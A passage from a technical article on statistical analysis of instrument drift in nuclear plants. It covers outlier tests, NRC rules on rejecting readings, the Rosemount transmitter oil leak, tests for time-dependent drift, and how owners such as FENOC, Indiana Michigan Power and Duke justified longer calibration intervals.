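For the 3 percent reading, the mean of all 31 records is 0.097 and the standard deviation is 0.667, so t is (3.00 − 0.097) / 0.667, or 4.35. The engineers compare t with a critical value that rises with the number of records, because the largest of many readings normally lies farther from the mean than the largest of a few. Indiana Michigan Power's table gives 2.18 for 10 records, 2.75 for 30, 2.82 for 31 to 35 and 3.21 for 100. Since 4.35 is above 2.82, the reading counts as an outlier.

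An extreme reading also inflates the standard deviation that engineers compare it with, which makes the test less sensitive. If the first 30 records have a standard deviation of 0.40 percent, the 31st reading has to reach about 1.34 percent for the test to catch it, rather than the 1.13 percent (2.82 × 0.40) that the first 30 records alone would imply.

The test also raises false alarms. With these critical values, the highest reading in a normally distributed group has a 5 percent chance of being flagged as an outlier. If the engineers also test the lowest reading, they will flag a reading in about one such group in ten. Muhlheim and colleagues describe more recent practice with Grubbs' test, which is the same calculation under another name. Its two-sided version keeps the total chance at 5 percent by raising the critical value for 30 records to 2.91. Both versions assume that the differences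 follow a normal distribution, so they will flag genuine readings more often where large drift is more common than that distribution predicts.

### The regulator's rule and the D.C. Cook exception

In the 1997 status report on the EPRI guideline, NRC staff allowed engineers to use such a test only to identify readings to examine. To reject a reading, engineers must document a specific, direct reason. The staff accepted five kinds of reason from the guideline, provided the plant can demonstrate them: transcription errors, calibration errors, faults in the calibration equipment, failed instruments and design deficiencies. Engineers must also leave the original value legible in the raw record and write the reason for rejecting it next to it.

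An undocumented change of scale or setpoint can also look like a large drift. Indiana Michigan Power counts such changes among the errors that engineers may find and correct. The NRC staff, however, wrote that an undocumented change shows that the data are unreliable, which may be a reason to reject the whole set and send the NRC an event report.

The staff also ruled out repeated passes, in which engineers delete the outliers, recalculate and test again. Suppose the two largest of the 30 original differences are 1.15 and 0.95 percent, both genuine. While the 3 percent reading is in the set, neither stands out. Once it is deleted, the standard deviation is back to 0.40 and the 1.15 reading has a t of 2.88, above the limit of 2.75. Deleting the 1.15 reading lowers the standard deviation to 0.34, and the 0.95 reading then has a t of 2.90. After that is deleted too, the bound is 0.75 percent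 instead of 1.02, and both genuine readings lie outside it. The remaining data may also pass a test for normality that the full set would have failed.

Indiana Michigan Power's guide for the Cook reactors is more lenient. Its engineers first look for the cause of every outlier, remove the readings they can show to be wrong, and recalculate. If any outliers remain, the engineers may remove the worst one without an explanation. In rare cases, with specific justification, they may remove up to 2.5 percent of the data. The guide forbids repeated passes and requires engineers to show the statistics before and after the removal, so a reviewer can see its effect.

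The guide allows engineers to remove only one reading because such outliers "may accurately represent instrument performance". That is a good reason not to remove even one. If the engineers in the invented case deleted the 3 percent reading, the bound would return to 1.02, but they could no longer claim 95 percent confidence that it covers 95 percent of the population. One such reading in 31 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

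### Two calibrations at Perry

When FENOC applied for longer calibration intervals at Perry, NRC reviewers asked whether it had excluded any readings on purely statistical grounds. It had done so in one analysis, of 6,088 readings from Rosemount 1153DB pressure transmitters. The company had removed one calibration of nine readings from each of two transmitters, less than 0.3 percent of the data.

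| Test input | Standard deviation with them | Standard deviation without them | Approximate 95/95 bound with them | Approximate 95/95 bound without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.615 | 0.381 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| Top of the range | 1.110 | 0.478 | 2.28 | 0.98 |

All figures are in percent of span. FENOC gave the standard deviations. The bounds assume nine readings per calibration, which gives about 676 calibrations and a tolerance factor of 2.05.

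FENOC acknowledged that removing the two calibrations made its analysis less conservative, but gave three reasons for doing so. The first was that they inflated the standard deviation. With them included, 94 percent of the readings lay within one standard deviation of the mean and 97 percent within one and a half, compared with about 68 and 87 percent in a normal distribution. The standard deviation was therefore too large to describe how most of the transmitters behaved.

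FENOC also explained that the plant later declared both transmitters failed and replaced them. If the plant had done so as soon as technicians found the extreme drift, the data would never have included the readings. This is close to one of the five reasons the NRC staff accepted, although FENOC itself listed the removal as having no specific justification.

FENOC's third argument was that an inflated drift prediction would hide problems, because engineers would later compare new calibration results with it. If a transmitter had shifted by 1.5 percent, engineers would investigate with a bound of 0.98 percent but not with one of 2.28 percent. FENOC judged that catching such cases over the years would do more for safety than keeping two odd calibrations in the analysis.

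The concern is reasonable, but a plant could keep the wide allowance in the setpoint calculation and still investigate every transmitter that moves by more than 1 percent. The argument therefore supports a narrow band for investigation, but it is little help in deciding how much margin to keep below the analytical limit.

A safety margin exists to cover rare large errors, so one could argue that engineers should never calculate it from data that leaves them out. This objection is strong against the invented deletion of one reading in 31, but weaker at Perry because the two errors there were so large. If the two transmitters had similar errors, each must have been off by roughly 9 percent of span at the bottom of the range and 18 percent at the top to raise the standard deviations as much as they did. The error at the top is nearly 40 times the standard deviation of the rest. A bound of 2.28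 percent would not have covered such errors either. They were also rare, at two in about 676, and their true rate is unlikely to exceed 1 percent, so leaving them out hardly affects the share of calibrations that the bound covers.

NRC staff had made a similar distinction in the status report. They wrote that rejecting outliers makes the results look slightly better when there is plenty of data, but may mask a real trend when there is too little. They advised reviewers to regard any rejection with considerable suspicion.

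If a transmitter is off by 18 percent of span, the plant has to rely on its other channels. But the two Perry transmitters came from a series with a known defect that could affect several channels at once, and FENOC did not say what caused their failures.

### The Rosemount oil leak

Inside these transmitters, a sealed module filled with silicone oil carries the process pressure to the sensing element. In some transmitters, a glass-to-metal seal failed and the oil leaked out very slowly.

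The NRC learned of the defect through Millstone 3 in Connecticut. According to Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's *Report of Substantial Safety Hazard* (1988), the plant had twelve Rosemount transmitters of one model, three in each of four cooling loops, to trip the reactor if water flow fell too low. Five of the twelve failed during the first fuel cycle, one at a time and in the unsafe direction. They had similar serial numbers, but Rosemount told the plant that the failures were random. The company recognized a trend only after the fifth.

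A leaking transmitter could at first look like one that was only drifting. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989) lists symptoms that operators had seen before failure, including a slow drift in either direction of about a quarter of a percent or more per month, a sluggish response, a signal that fluctuated less than usual, and readings that departed from those of the other channels. It adds that in some cases operators might see no symptoms. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) describes a sustained drift as the earliest symptom in operation.

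At a quarter of a percent per month, a leak that began three months before a calibration would produce a difference of 0.75 percent, well inside the invented bound of 1.02. The technicians would adjust the transmitter and return it to service. By the next calibration, 18 months later, it could be off by 4.5 percent. An outlier test might catch the second reading but not the first, because it selects readings by size, not cause. A run of shifts in the same direction would be a better clue, and the NRC asked plants to review past records, such as each transmitter's last three calibrations.

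The test also becomes weaker when several instruments have the same fault. Here is what happens when engineers add more than one reading of 3 percent to the 30 original records:

| Readings of 3 percent added | Standard deviation | t for each of them | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.35 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.38 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 2.52 | 2.82 |

With four bad transmitters in the group, the test finds no outliers, because each extreme reading increases the standard deviation and so makes the others harder to detect.

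The NRC's demand for a documented cause doesn't fully solve this problem either. Nobody could confirm a leak without destroying the sensing module. Rosemount did that with the Millstone transmitters and found the loss of oil, but still considered the failures random. An engineer could then have rejected all five records, each for a specific and correct reason, and produced a drift estimate that didn't reflect the defect at all. Many plants also had no way to recognize the pattern. According to an NRC inspection summary (1994), Rosemount apparently failed to inform all its customers of the oil losses from about August 1984 to December 1988.

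Engineers therefore need to keep the rejected readings and study them as a group. In the status report, NRC staff similarly wanted plants to check each group of instruments for past failure modes that a simple compilation of calibration data may not reveal. At Perry, FENOC reviewed failed surveillance tests separately and compared the failures by manufacturer and model.

The defect affected more transmitters than were on the first lists. By March 1990, Rosemount had confirmed about 90 failures from oil loss. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) reports about 50 more, and an increase in the number of transmitters in suspect manufacturing lots from about 1,075 to about 1,700. Many confirmed or suspected failures had occurred outside those lots. High operating pressure was the most important factor, followed by time in service. Rosemount multiplied the two and set a threshold of 60,000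 psi-months for some transmitters and 130,000 for others. A transmitter that passed its threshold without failing was less likely to fail later. At 2,000 pounds per square inch, a transmitter takes 30 months to reach the lower threshold.

NRC staff warned that the normal calibration interval might be too long to detect a leak. They asked plants to either replace older reactor trip system transmitters that operated above 1,500 pounds per square inch or check them every month. Once a transmitter had passed its threshold, plants could apply for a longer interval of up to 24 months.

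Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, in *Rosemount Transmitters* (1989), estimated how much the failures had raised the risk at Millstone 3. For two kinds of accident involving a coolant pump, the chance of the protection system failing when needed could have risen 64-fold, from about 5 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. All three transmitters in each loop were of the same make, and the safety analysis relied on no other kind of trip signal for those accidents. Over all the accidents the plant was designed for, the average increase was only 12 percent, and the estimated frequency of a core melt rose by about 1 percent. The company assumed that failures could go unnoticed for up to 18 months, although operators had caught four of the five by comparing channels. That assumption probably overstates the danger at Millstone, but comparing channels would help less at a plant where all three transmitters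 leaked together.

Plants replaced the older transmitters or monitored them more closely, and Rosemount changed its manufacturing process. By late 1992, only one transmitter made after July 11, 1989 was known to have failed from oil loss. NRC staff recorded a significant drop in failures in *Issue 176* and closed the matter without new requirements. By January 2000, Perry had one transmitter left that could fail this way, on a channel that isolates the main steam lines when the flow is too high. FENOC argued that a single suspect transmitter could not cause a common failure, and that operators would probably notice a leak by comparing the transmitter's readings with those of the other channels.

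## Whether drift grows with the time between calibrations

Suppose the 30 invented records, which gave a bound of 1.02 percent of span, all cover intervals of about 18 months. A plant that wants to calibrate every 24 months has to allow for drift over up to 30 months, because of the 25 percent extension. The bound stays at 1.02 percent of span if drift does not grow with time, but rises to 1.70 percent if drift grows in proportion to time.

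### Moving averages and widening spreads

Engineers use "time-dependent drift" for two different things. The average drift of a group can move as time passes, or the spread can widen while the average stays where it was. It is also possible that neither happens. In these invented figures, in percent of span, the spread is the standard deviation:

| Behavior | Average after 6 months | Spread after 6 months | Average after 24 months | Spread after 24 months |
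|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | +0.10 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| Widening spread | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No growth | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The average drift moves only if something pushes most of the instruments the same way, such as springs that all slowly lose tension. The spread widens when each instrument drifts in its own direction. After two years some read high and others low, so the average can be close to zero even though many instruments are well off. If neither the average nor the spread grows with the time between calibrations, the differences between as-left and as-found readings come from something that does not depend on that time, possibly calibration error or a shift that occurs soon after technicians return the instrument to service and then stops.

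If the average drift grows with the time between calibrations, it adds a bias in one direction, and if the spread grows, the allowance for drift has to be wider in both directions. If neither grows, a longer interval needs no extra allowance.

The same instruments can show either pattern, depending on how engineers group the records. Suppose 20 transmitters each drift at their own steady rate, half upward and half downward. As the time between calibrations grows, the average drift in any one transmitter's records moves further from zero, while the average across the pooled records stays near zero and the spread widens.

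This helps explain why calibration specialists and the NRC look for different things. Castrup (2005), in *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, describes a method for instruments in general, not only those in nuclear plants. He assumes that the average moves with time and that the variance, the square of the standard deviation, stays constant. He then fits a curve through zero to the calibration differences:

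predicted drift = b₁t + b₂t² + …

where t is the time since calibration. The next calibration is due when the confidence that the instrument is still within tolerance falls to a chosen level, or when the uncertainty of the prediction reaches a chosen limit. That uncertainty grows with time in this method, but only because a few records cannot fix the curve exactly.

In Castrup's example, seven visits give six differences, and the fitted line falls by about 0.001 millimeters a day. Most of that slope comes from one difference of −0.415, and without it the rate would be about 0.0004 millimeters a day. Castrup mentions that another author has developed a version of the method for a variance that changes with time.

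In the 1997 status report that FENOC quotes, NRC staff instead asked for "time-dependent drift" to mean a change in the standard deviation of a group's drift. The standard deviation matters more for pooled records, because the average can stay flat whether all the transmitters are within 0.2 percent of the true value or some are 2 percent too high and others 2 percent too low. But a setpoint calculation also needs the average, and engineers following the Cook guide test both.

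### The tests in the D.C. Cook guide

Engineers at Cook begin with a scatter plot of drift against the length of the calibration interval. They fit a least-squares line to see whether the average drift changes with interval length, and judge by eye whether the points spread out more as the intervals get longer.

The engineers then sort the records into bins by interval length. Indiana Michigan Power normally uses limits of 45, 135, 230, 460, 690 and 900 days, with one more bin for longer intervals. These limits match the usual calibration schedules plus the permitted extension, so the bin from 461 to 690 days holds most 18-month calibrations. For each bin, the engineers calculate the mean and standard deviation and plot both against the average interval.

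A bin is valid if it holds more than five records and more than 10 percent of the total. At least two bins must be valid, including the one with the most records. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, according to the guide. If only one bin is valid, the engineers skip the remaining tests. They then treat the drift as moderately time-dependent unless the scatter plot gives overwhelming evidence otherwise.

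If there are enough valid bins, they fit two regression lines. One uses the drift with its sign and shows movement of the average. The other uses the absolute value, meaning the size of the drift regardless of direction. In a normal distribution centered on zero, the average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so it rises as the spread widens. For each line, any of three results counts as a sign of time dependence:

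- R squared, the share of the variation in drift that the line accounts for, is above 0.09.
- The p value is below 0.05. This is the probability of a slope at least this steep if there were no trend.
- The F value, which compares the variation along the line with the variation around it, is above its critical value at the 5 percent level.

The guide presents these as separate tests, but with time as the only explanatory variable the p and F tests always agree. R squared is also tied to F:

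F = (n − 2) × R² / (1 − R²)

where n is the number of records. With 30 records, an R squared of 0.09 gives an F of 2.8 and a p value of about 0.11, so the R squared test can detect a trend that the other two miss. With more than about 43 records the order reverses. With 200, the p value falls below 0.05 once R squared reaches 0.02, and a trend can be statistically clear while time explains very little of the drift.

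The engineers look at the plots before they accept a test result. If drift seems to shrink with time, or the fitted line for the average crosses zero, they normally assume no time dependence, because they do not expect instruments to behave that way. If the plots show a marked increase, they call the drift strongly time-dependent regardless of the test results.

EPRI analyzed records from several plants and found no significant growth in drift with the time between calibrations. It concluded only that any growth was small compared with the other errors in the data.

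### The circularity objection

NRC staff objected that "regression analysis cannot distinguish drift uncertainty time dependency", meaning a change in the spread of drift over time. They said that using regression to rule out such a change is circular reasoning. They also warned that the slope of a fitted line can result from the sample size.

In an invented set of four records, two instruments drift by +0.2 and −0.2 percent over 6 months, and two others drift by +0.8 and −0.8 percent over 24 months. The least-squares line through these points is flat, even though the spread is four times as large at 24 months. The standard test of the slope also assumes that the scatter around the line is the same at every interval, so an engineer who treats the flat line as proof of constant scatter is assuming what they meant to prove.

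The objection holds for regressions on signed drift, but it would not hold for regressions on absolute values. In the same four records, the average absolute drift rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and a regression on absolute values fits the increase perfectly.

Florida Power Corporation, the owner of the Crystal River 3 plant, had turned to absolute values two years before the status report. NRC staff had questioned its methods for the plant in a telephone conference. In *Technical Specification Change Request No. 202, Supplement 1* (1995), the company promised to run a regression on absolute drift wherever it based setpoints on historical data, and to plot drift by interval and by date.

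FENOC agreed with much of the criticism. It wrote that neither version of the EPRI guideline had adequately established whether drift depends on the interval. At Perry it compared the standard deviations of different bins, fitted lines to signed and absolute drift, and, where it had enough samples, fitted lines to the bins' means and standard deviations. If there were too few records for these tests, it assumed that drift grows with the interval.

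That assumption is a better answer to the NRC than the additional tests, because under it a lack of evidence leads to a larger allowance. But both companies left the bound unchanged when their tests showed no relation between drift and time, and such tests can miss real growth in drift.

NRC reviewers also considered the number and size of FENOC's bins arbitrary, and the whole procedure invalid if engineers chose the bins after seeing the data. FENOC replied that it divided the records by calibration frequency, and only to look for time dependence. It had looked at the records before dividing them. Looking first does little harm if engineers see only the dates, but if they see how drift varies, they could create or remove a trend by moving the bin limits.

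The staff itself preferred to reverse the burden of proof. A plant would choose a model of how the spread grows and show with high probability that the real spread stays within it. This is much harder than failing to find a trend. Suppose a plant has 15 records at 18 months and 15 at 24, and both groups have the same standard deviation. At 95 percent confidence, the true spread at 24 months could still be nearly 60 percent larger than at 18, so these records can't rule out growth in proportion to time, which would make it only 33 percent larger.

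### When most records have the same interval

When plants calibrate instruments during refueling outages, most of the records cover intervals of similar length. Florida Power Corporation pointed out that a regression line of drift against time then pivots around the most common interval and may show no correlation.

The standard error of the slope, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it, is

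s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the scatter around the line, t is each interval and t̄ is the average interval. If the 30 invented records all lie close to 18 months, with a standard deviation of half a month, the standard error is 0.15 percent of span per month. Over the 12 months from 18 to 30, that amounts to 1.8 percent, which is more than the whole drift bound. If the intervals had a standard deviation of 8 months, the figure would be 0.11 percent.

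Even well-separated intervals may not be enough to detect growth in drift. With 15 records at 18 months and 15 at 24, an F test of the two variances at the 5 percent level has about one chance in eight of detecting growth with the square root of time, and about one in four of detecting growth in proportion to time. The calibration errors in the differences reduce these chances further.

FENOC had few long intervals and mostly compared calibrations at about 18 months with those at one, three or six months. It argued that a new cause of drift seemed unlikely to appear between 18 and 24 months. This is plausible for slow wandering, but less so for a fault that takes time to develop, such as the Rosemount oil leak. NRC staff considered it unresolved whether 18-month records apply to intervals longer than 24 months, partly because instruments left alone that long might fail in new ways.

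The short and long intervals may also come from different devices, or from different periods in the plant's life. If technicians test the bistables every three months and the transmitters every 18 months, comparing short intervals with long ones also compares bistables with transmitters.

The staff wanted records covering at least the proposed interval, and preferably several times that long. They suggested using data on near-identical instruments from other plants or industries. They also accepted that a plant might have to conclude that its data were insufficient.

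An instrument may also drift more as it gets older, even if the time between calibrations stays the same. Engineers can check this by plotting drift against the calendar date. Indiana Michigan Power does not normally include that plot in a drift study, though it can be useful in planning maintenance.

### Long intervals constructed from short ones

Plants can also obtain long intervals from their own records if technicians left an instrument alone for several visits. Here is an invented trip unit that technicians tested every three months without adjusting it:

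| Visit | Trip point (percent of span) | Change since the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 87.0 | |
| April | 87.1 | +0.1 |
| July | 87.3 | +0.2 |
| October | 87.2 | −0.1 |
| January | 87.4 | +0.2 |

The first and last readings give a 12-month difference of +0.4. The NRC's status report requires engineers to ignore the readings in between when they construct such an interval.

Engineers are also not allowed to count the 12-month difference alongside the four quarterly ones. It is the sum of those four, so a plant that lists all five has only four pieces of information. The duplication would affect both the tolerance factor and the tests for growth, so the staff told engineers to use either the combined intervals or the shorter ones. At Perry, FENOC reduced its sample size when it combined intervals.

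Overlapping intervals cause the same problem. An engineer could take three six-month differences from the table, starting in January, April and July, but the second shares three months with each of the others, so the year still contains only two separate six-month periods.

Constructed intervals can also understate drift, because technicians adjust the instruments that have drifted most, which leaves the long unadjusted runs to come mainly from the steadiest ones. Indiana Michigan Power limits this effect by allowing the method only where technicians made adjustments in less than 5 percent of the data. It also warns that testing a switch moves its mechanical parts, which may change the next reading. A switch left untouched for a year might therefore behave differently from one tested every quarter.

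### Three ways to extrapolate the bound

If a plant has no records as long as the new interval, it has to project the bound. The owners used three rules, which give these results for the 1.02 percent bound:

| Rule | Multiplier from 18 to 30 months | New bound (percent of span) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1.02 |
| Square root of the time ratio | √(30/18) = 1.29 | 1.32 |
| The time ratio itself | 30/18 = 1.67 | 1.70 |

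The square root follows from assuming that drift in one period has no influence on drift in the next. Divide the 18 months into three periods of six months, and the 30 months into five. Let the drift in each period have a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so

variance over 18 months = 3σ²

variance over 30 months = 5σ²

The ratio of the standard deviations is √(5/3), or 1.29. Periods of any other length give the same result.

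Florida Power Corporation writes the rule differently. It starts with the bound for the average interval in the records and combines it with the drift for the remaining time by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. For the invented bound of 1.02, this is √(1.02² + (12/18) × 1.02²), which is again 1.32. The company took the method from the industry's recommended practice for projecting manufacturers' drift figures.

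The time ratio is correct if every instrument keeps drifting at its own steady rate, as a transmitter with a slow oil leak might. Real instruments may fall between these cases. If the correlation between the drift in any two six-month periods is r, the variance over n periods is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

This gives the square-root rule when r is 0 and the time ratio when r is 1. A correlation of just 0.3 raises the multiplier to 1.51 and the bound to 1.54 percent. A plant that uses the square root should therefore have some reason to think that its instruments do not keep drifting in the same direction.

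However, the calibration error in the differences should not grow with the interval. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.20 percent for drift over 18 months and 0.47 percent for the differences. If drift grows in proportion to time, these rise to 0.33 and 0.54 percent at 30 months. The differences therefore increase by 15 percent, which is less than the 29 percent the square-root rule allows. If most of the 0.47 were drift that grew in proportion to time, the rule would allow too little.

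The owners applied the rules as follows:

| Company and plant | Tests show no growth | Evidence is unclear | Tests show growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Power Corporation, Crystal River 3 | No change | Square root | Square root |
| FENOC, Perry | No change | Square root | Time ratio |
| Indiana Michigan Power, Cook | Usually square root | Square root | Time ratio |

The Cook policy is the most cautious of the three because it rarely treats a failure to find growth as proof that there is none. The Cook guide is less cautious about the time ratio, which it measures from the longest interval in the data. If 29 of the invented records cover 18 months and one covers 25, the engineers multiply by 30/25 or its square root. The bound is then 1.22 or 1.12 percent, instead of the 1.70 or 1.32 percent they would get by measuring from 18 months. One long record can't show how the other 29 instruments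 would have drifted in the additional seven months.

The guide also applies the square root to a bias when it classifies the average drift as moderately time-dependent. The derivation above does not support that, because average drifts over successive periods add directly. If drift averages +0.20 percent over 18 months and continues at the same rate, the average reaches +0.33 percent at 30 months, but the square root gives only +0.26 percent.

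### The Barksdale pressure switches at Monticello

*Instrument Drift Analysis, Barksdale B2T-A12SS Pressure Switches*, from the Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant in Minnesota, shows how engineers reach a decision when the tests disagree. It covers records from 1971 to 2003 for eight switches, four that sense reactor pressure and four that sense pressure at the turbine. Each switch has a span of 1,150 pounds per square inch (psi). The study's tolerance factor is 2.143, the value for 200 to 249 records.

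The differences had a standard deviation of 8.22 psi. Their average was only 0.59 psi in magnitude, and the engineers ignored this bias. The 95/95 bound was 17.6 psi, or about 1.5 percent of span, which the study rounds up to 1.6 percent.

Four bins were valid, covering intervals of up to 1.25 months, 7.5 to 15 months, 15 to 22.5 months and 22.5 to 30 months. The tests gave these results:

| Test | Result |
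|---|---|
| Standard deviation by bin | Rises from the first bin to the second, then falls, but stays above the first |
| F test of the largest and smallest bin variances | Indicates growth |
| R squared, signed and absolute drift | Below 0.09, no sign of time dependence |
| p and F tests, signed and absolute drift | Indicate time dependence |

The conflict between R squared and p is expected with so many records. For both results to hold, time must account for between 2 and 9 percent of the variation in drift. The F test between bins also overstates the evidence somewhat, because the engineers compared the two most different of the four bins as if they had chosen them in advance.

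As a precaution, Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant treated the spread as strongly time-dependent. It multiplied 17.6 psi by 30/23.9, where 23.9 months is the average interval in the longest bin, and reported 22.2 psi, or 2.0 percent of span. The square-root rule would have given 19.7 psi. The plant's setpoint calculations already allowed 23.0 psi for one group of switches and 24.5 psi for the other, so it did not have to change them.

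The records of the four reactor-pressure switches give little support for strong growth. The standard deviation of drift is 7.0 psi both for the twelve intervals of about a month and for the sixteen intervals of 23 to 25 months. Without a single reading of +19 psi, the figure for the short intervals falls to 4.9 psi. The short intervals also all date from 1971 to 1973, when the switches were newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time since calibration.

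For these four switches, the average drift is +2.3 psi after about a month and −3.4 psi after about two years. A straight line through those averages would reach about −5 psi at 30 months. The engineers dismissed the trend in the average because the fitted line crossed zero, but this is a weak reason because the drift can keep growing after the crossing.

The same four switches also moved together, as these differences in psi show:

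| Calibration | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C | Switch D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | −11 | −11 | −6 | −15 |
| October 1994 | +12 | +13 | +6 | +10 |
| May 1996 | −14 | −12 | 0 | −6 |

Four switches that drifted independently would be unlikely to change direction together like this. Two of the turbine switches, in another building, had also risen, by 16.5 and 18 psi, when technicians calibrated them eight days after the October 1994 visit. A test gauge that read high that month could explain all six increases, and a difference in temperature might explain some of them. Either explanation would mean that much of the measured drift is calibration error and the p and F tests, which treat every record as independent, overstate the evidence for a trend.

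## How plants justify a longer surveillance interval

At Monticello, the projected drift of 22.2 psi was within the existing allowances of 23.0 and 24.5 psi, but an owner has to show more than this before the plant can calibrate less often. Surveillance intervals have traditionally been part of the license, so changing one requires an amendment. Owners have based their applications on Generic Letter 91-04, the 1991 letter on 24-month fuel cycles. Following the letter is voluntary, but the NRC warned that deviating from it would lengthen the review.

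### The seven premises

An enclosure to the letter lists seven points for the owner to address in arguing that the instruments will still perform their function if technicians calibrate them every 24 months, or every 30 at most.

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past drift exceeded acceptable limits only on rare occasions | A count from the calibration records, and judgment about what is acceptable and what is rare |
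| The owner knows the drift of each type of instrument with high probability and confidence | A calculation from the records, and judgment about pooling and outliers |
| The owner knows this for 30 months as well | A projection, and judgment about how drift grows |
| The projected drift fits the setpoint calculation, or the owner changes the setpoint or the safety analysis | Arithmetic |
| Operators can still shut the plant down safely using instruments that have drifted this far | Mostly judgment |
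| The limits in the test procedures agree with the setpoint and safety analyses | A comparison of documents |
| The owner will monitor later calibrations | A promise |

Only the count of past excesses and the drift over the existing interval come directly from measurements. The 30-month figure is usually a forecast, because few plants have gone that long without calibrating their instruments. The Robinson plant in South Carolina did so by accident after it incorrectly changed the calibration interval for one tank's instruments to about eight years, according to the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant, Unit No. 2* (2018). Technicians calibrated the instruments in 2016, after about seven years, and found them within tolerance. This is direct evidence about a long interval, but the tank has only two transmitters, so it is weak evidence about other instruments.

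Counting how often drift has exceeded its limit is useful even after engineers have calculated a 95/95 bound, because the count doesn't depend on a normal distribution or a rule for how drift grows. If, according to the bound, drift should almost never exceed the limit, but technicians keep finding that it does, something is wrong with the bound or the limit. The NRC's own reason for the count is that if drift already exceeds its limits too often, a longer interval would make the problem worse.

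NRC staff also expected the records to show that tests other than calibration reveal most faults. A fault that only calibration can reveal can now go undetected for up to 30 months instead of 22.5. At Robinson in December 2012, checks done more often than calibration showed that two level transmitters on a water tank differed by more than 5 percent. Duke Energy, the plant's owner, replaced both.

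Duke also relied on frequent tests to limit the size of its drift study. It left out the parts of a channel that technicians test every 92 days, since that test would continue to reveal their drift. It included the transmitters because the 92-day test does not cover them.

The premise about safe shutdown has the least supporting data. It concerns the instruments operators read while bringing the plant to a safe state, including those they would use if they had to leave the control room. Duke did no separate drift analysis for the instruments outside the control room, and some of them had no error calculation. Where Duke needed a figure, it could take one from a calculation for the same make and model in a similar installation. The NRC accepted this approach.

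NRC staff had found that owners ran into problems when asked to compare the procedures with the analyses. At Robinson, Duke decided to revise seven procedures. Three now specify a minimum temperature for the calibration because the total error left little margin. Another three now require technicians to record as-found readings for a string of connected devices, which are needed to check the string's drift estimate later.

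### Comparing projected drift with the setpoint allowance

Suppose the setpoint calculation for the invented instruments allows 1.0 percent of span for drift, 1.0 for test equipment and 0.5 for calibration accuracy. Engineers combine these as independent random errors:

√(1.0² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.5 percent of span

Plants compare the projected drift with this 1.5 percent, not with the 1.0 percent for drift alone, because the projected drift includes all three errors. The bound from the 18-month records was 1.02 percent.

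| Rule for projecting to 30 months | Projected drift (percent of span) | Comparison with 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the time ratio | 1.32 | Fits, with 0.18 to spare |
| The time ratio itself | 1.70 | Too large by 0.20 |

Both rows use the same records, so the plant's case depends on how it assumes drift will grow. The square-root projection has a margin of 0.18, but a correlation of just over 0.2 between the drift in any two six-month periods would raise the projection to 1.5, leaving no margin.

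The projection also depends on the starting interval. At Robinson, Duke measured the extension to 30 months from 22.5 months, the longest interval the old license allowed, rather than from 18. This multiplies drift by 1.15 if it grows with the square root of time and by 1.33 if it grows linearly. If the invented plant did the same, its projections would be 1.18 and 1.36 percent, and both would fit. This method is right if the starting figure covers 22.5 months of drift, but if that figure comes from records that average 18 months, the projection omits 4.5 months of growth.

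Duke updated its setpoint calculations with the projected drift. Where a calculation needed more margin, Duke's engineers could replace the three separate terms with the projected drift, as at Cook. Duke did not have to change any setpoint or allowable value in the technical specifications, or any safety analysis. NRC staff audited three sample calculations and found them consistent with the EPRI guideline.

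### What owners can do when the drift does not fit

Suppose a high-pressure trip, like the earlier one, has an analytical limit of 90 percent of span, an allowable value of 88 percent, and 2 percent reserved for errors that calibration does not reveal. Here the plant has allowed 1.5 percent for drift and calibration errors, so the setpoint is 86.5 percent. If the instruments can drift by 1.70 percent, the trip could come as late as 86.5 + 1.7 + 2.0 = 90.2 percent, which is 0.2 percent of span above the analytical limit.

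The owner can lower the setpoint to 86.3, which reduces the operating margin by 0.2 percent of span. Or its analysts can repeat the safety analysis and keep the current setpoint if a trip at 90.2 still protects the plant. The 1991 letter provides for both remedies. A new trip setpoint requires a change to the technical specifications, and a new safety analysis has to confirm that the plant would not exceed its safety limits.

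Sometimes the calculation has spare margin. If the 1.7 and 2.0 percent errors are random and independent, they combine to 2.6 percent instead of 3.7, and the latest trip would come at about 89.1. But technicians could still find the channel at 88.2, which is beyond its allowable value.

Widening the as-found tolerance from 1.5 to 1.7 percent would stop technicians from reporting normal drift as a fault, but it adds no margin below the analytical limit, so it works only where there is already enough margin. Duke generally kept the tolerances it had calculated for 22.5 months, although drift over 30 months could be larger. This is more cautious than widening them, because more instruments will fall outside the tolerance and get an engineer's attention.

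The allowable value may have to change when the additional drift is in a part that the test doesn't cover. Suppose technicians check the bistable every quarter but check the transmitter only during refueling outages. If the transmitter may now drift 0.2 percent more between outages, the highest acceptable reading in the quarterly test has to fall from 88 to 87.8 percent.

Indiana Michigan Power proposed several stricter allowable values when it applied for 24-month intervals at D.C. Cook in 2004. These are some of them:

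| Function | Existing allowable value | Proposed allowable value |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator water level, low-low (Unit 2) | At least 19.2% | At least 20.8% |
| Steam generator water level, low (Unit 2) | At least 24.0% | At least 25.0% |
| Reactor coolant flow, low | At least 89.1% | At least 89.6% |
| Pressurizer pressure, low (Unit 1) | At least 1,865 psi | At least 1,868 psi |
| Low electrical frequency at the coolant pumps (Unit 1) | At least 57.4 Hz | At least 58.22 Hz |
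| Containment pressure, high | At most 1.2 psi | At most 1.17 psi |

A steam generator uses heat from the reactor to boil water for the turbine. Its low-low level trip acts when the water falls too far, so a higher minimum is stricter. The company found enough margin in the existing safety analyses for all the changes and left every analytical limit unchanged.

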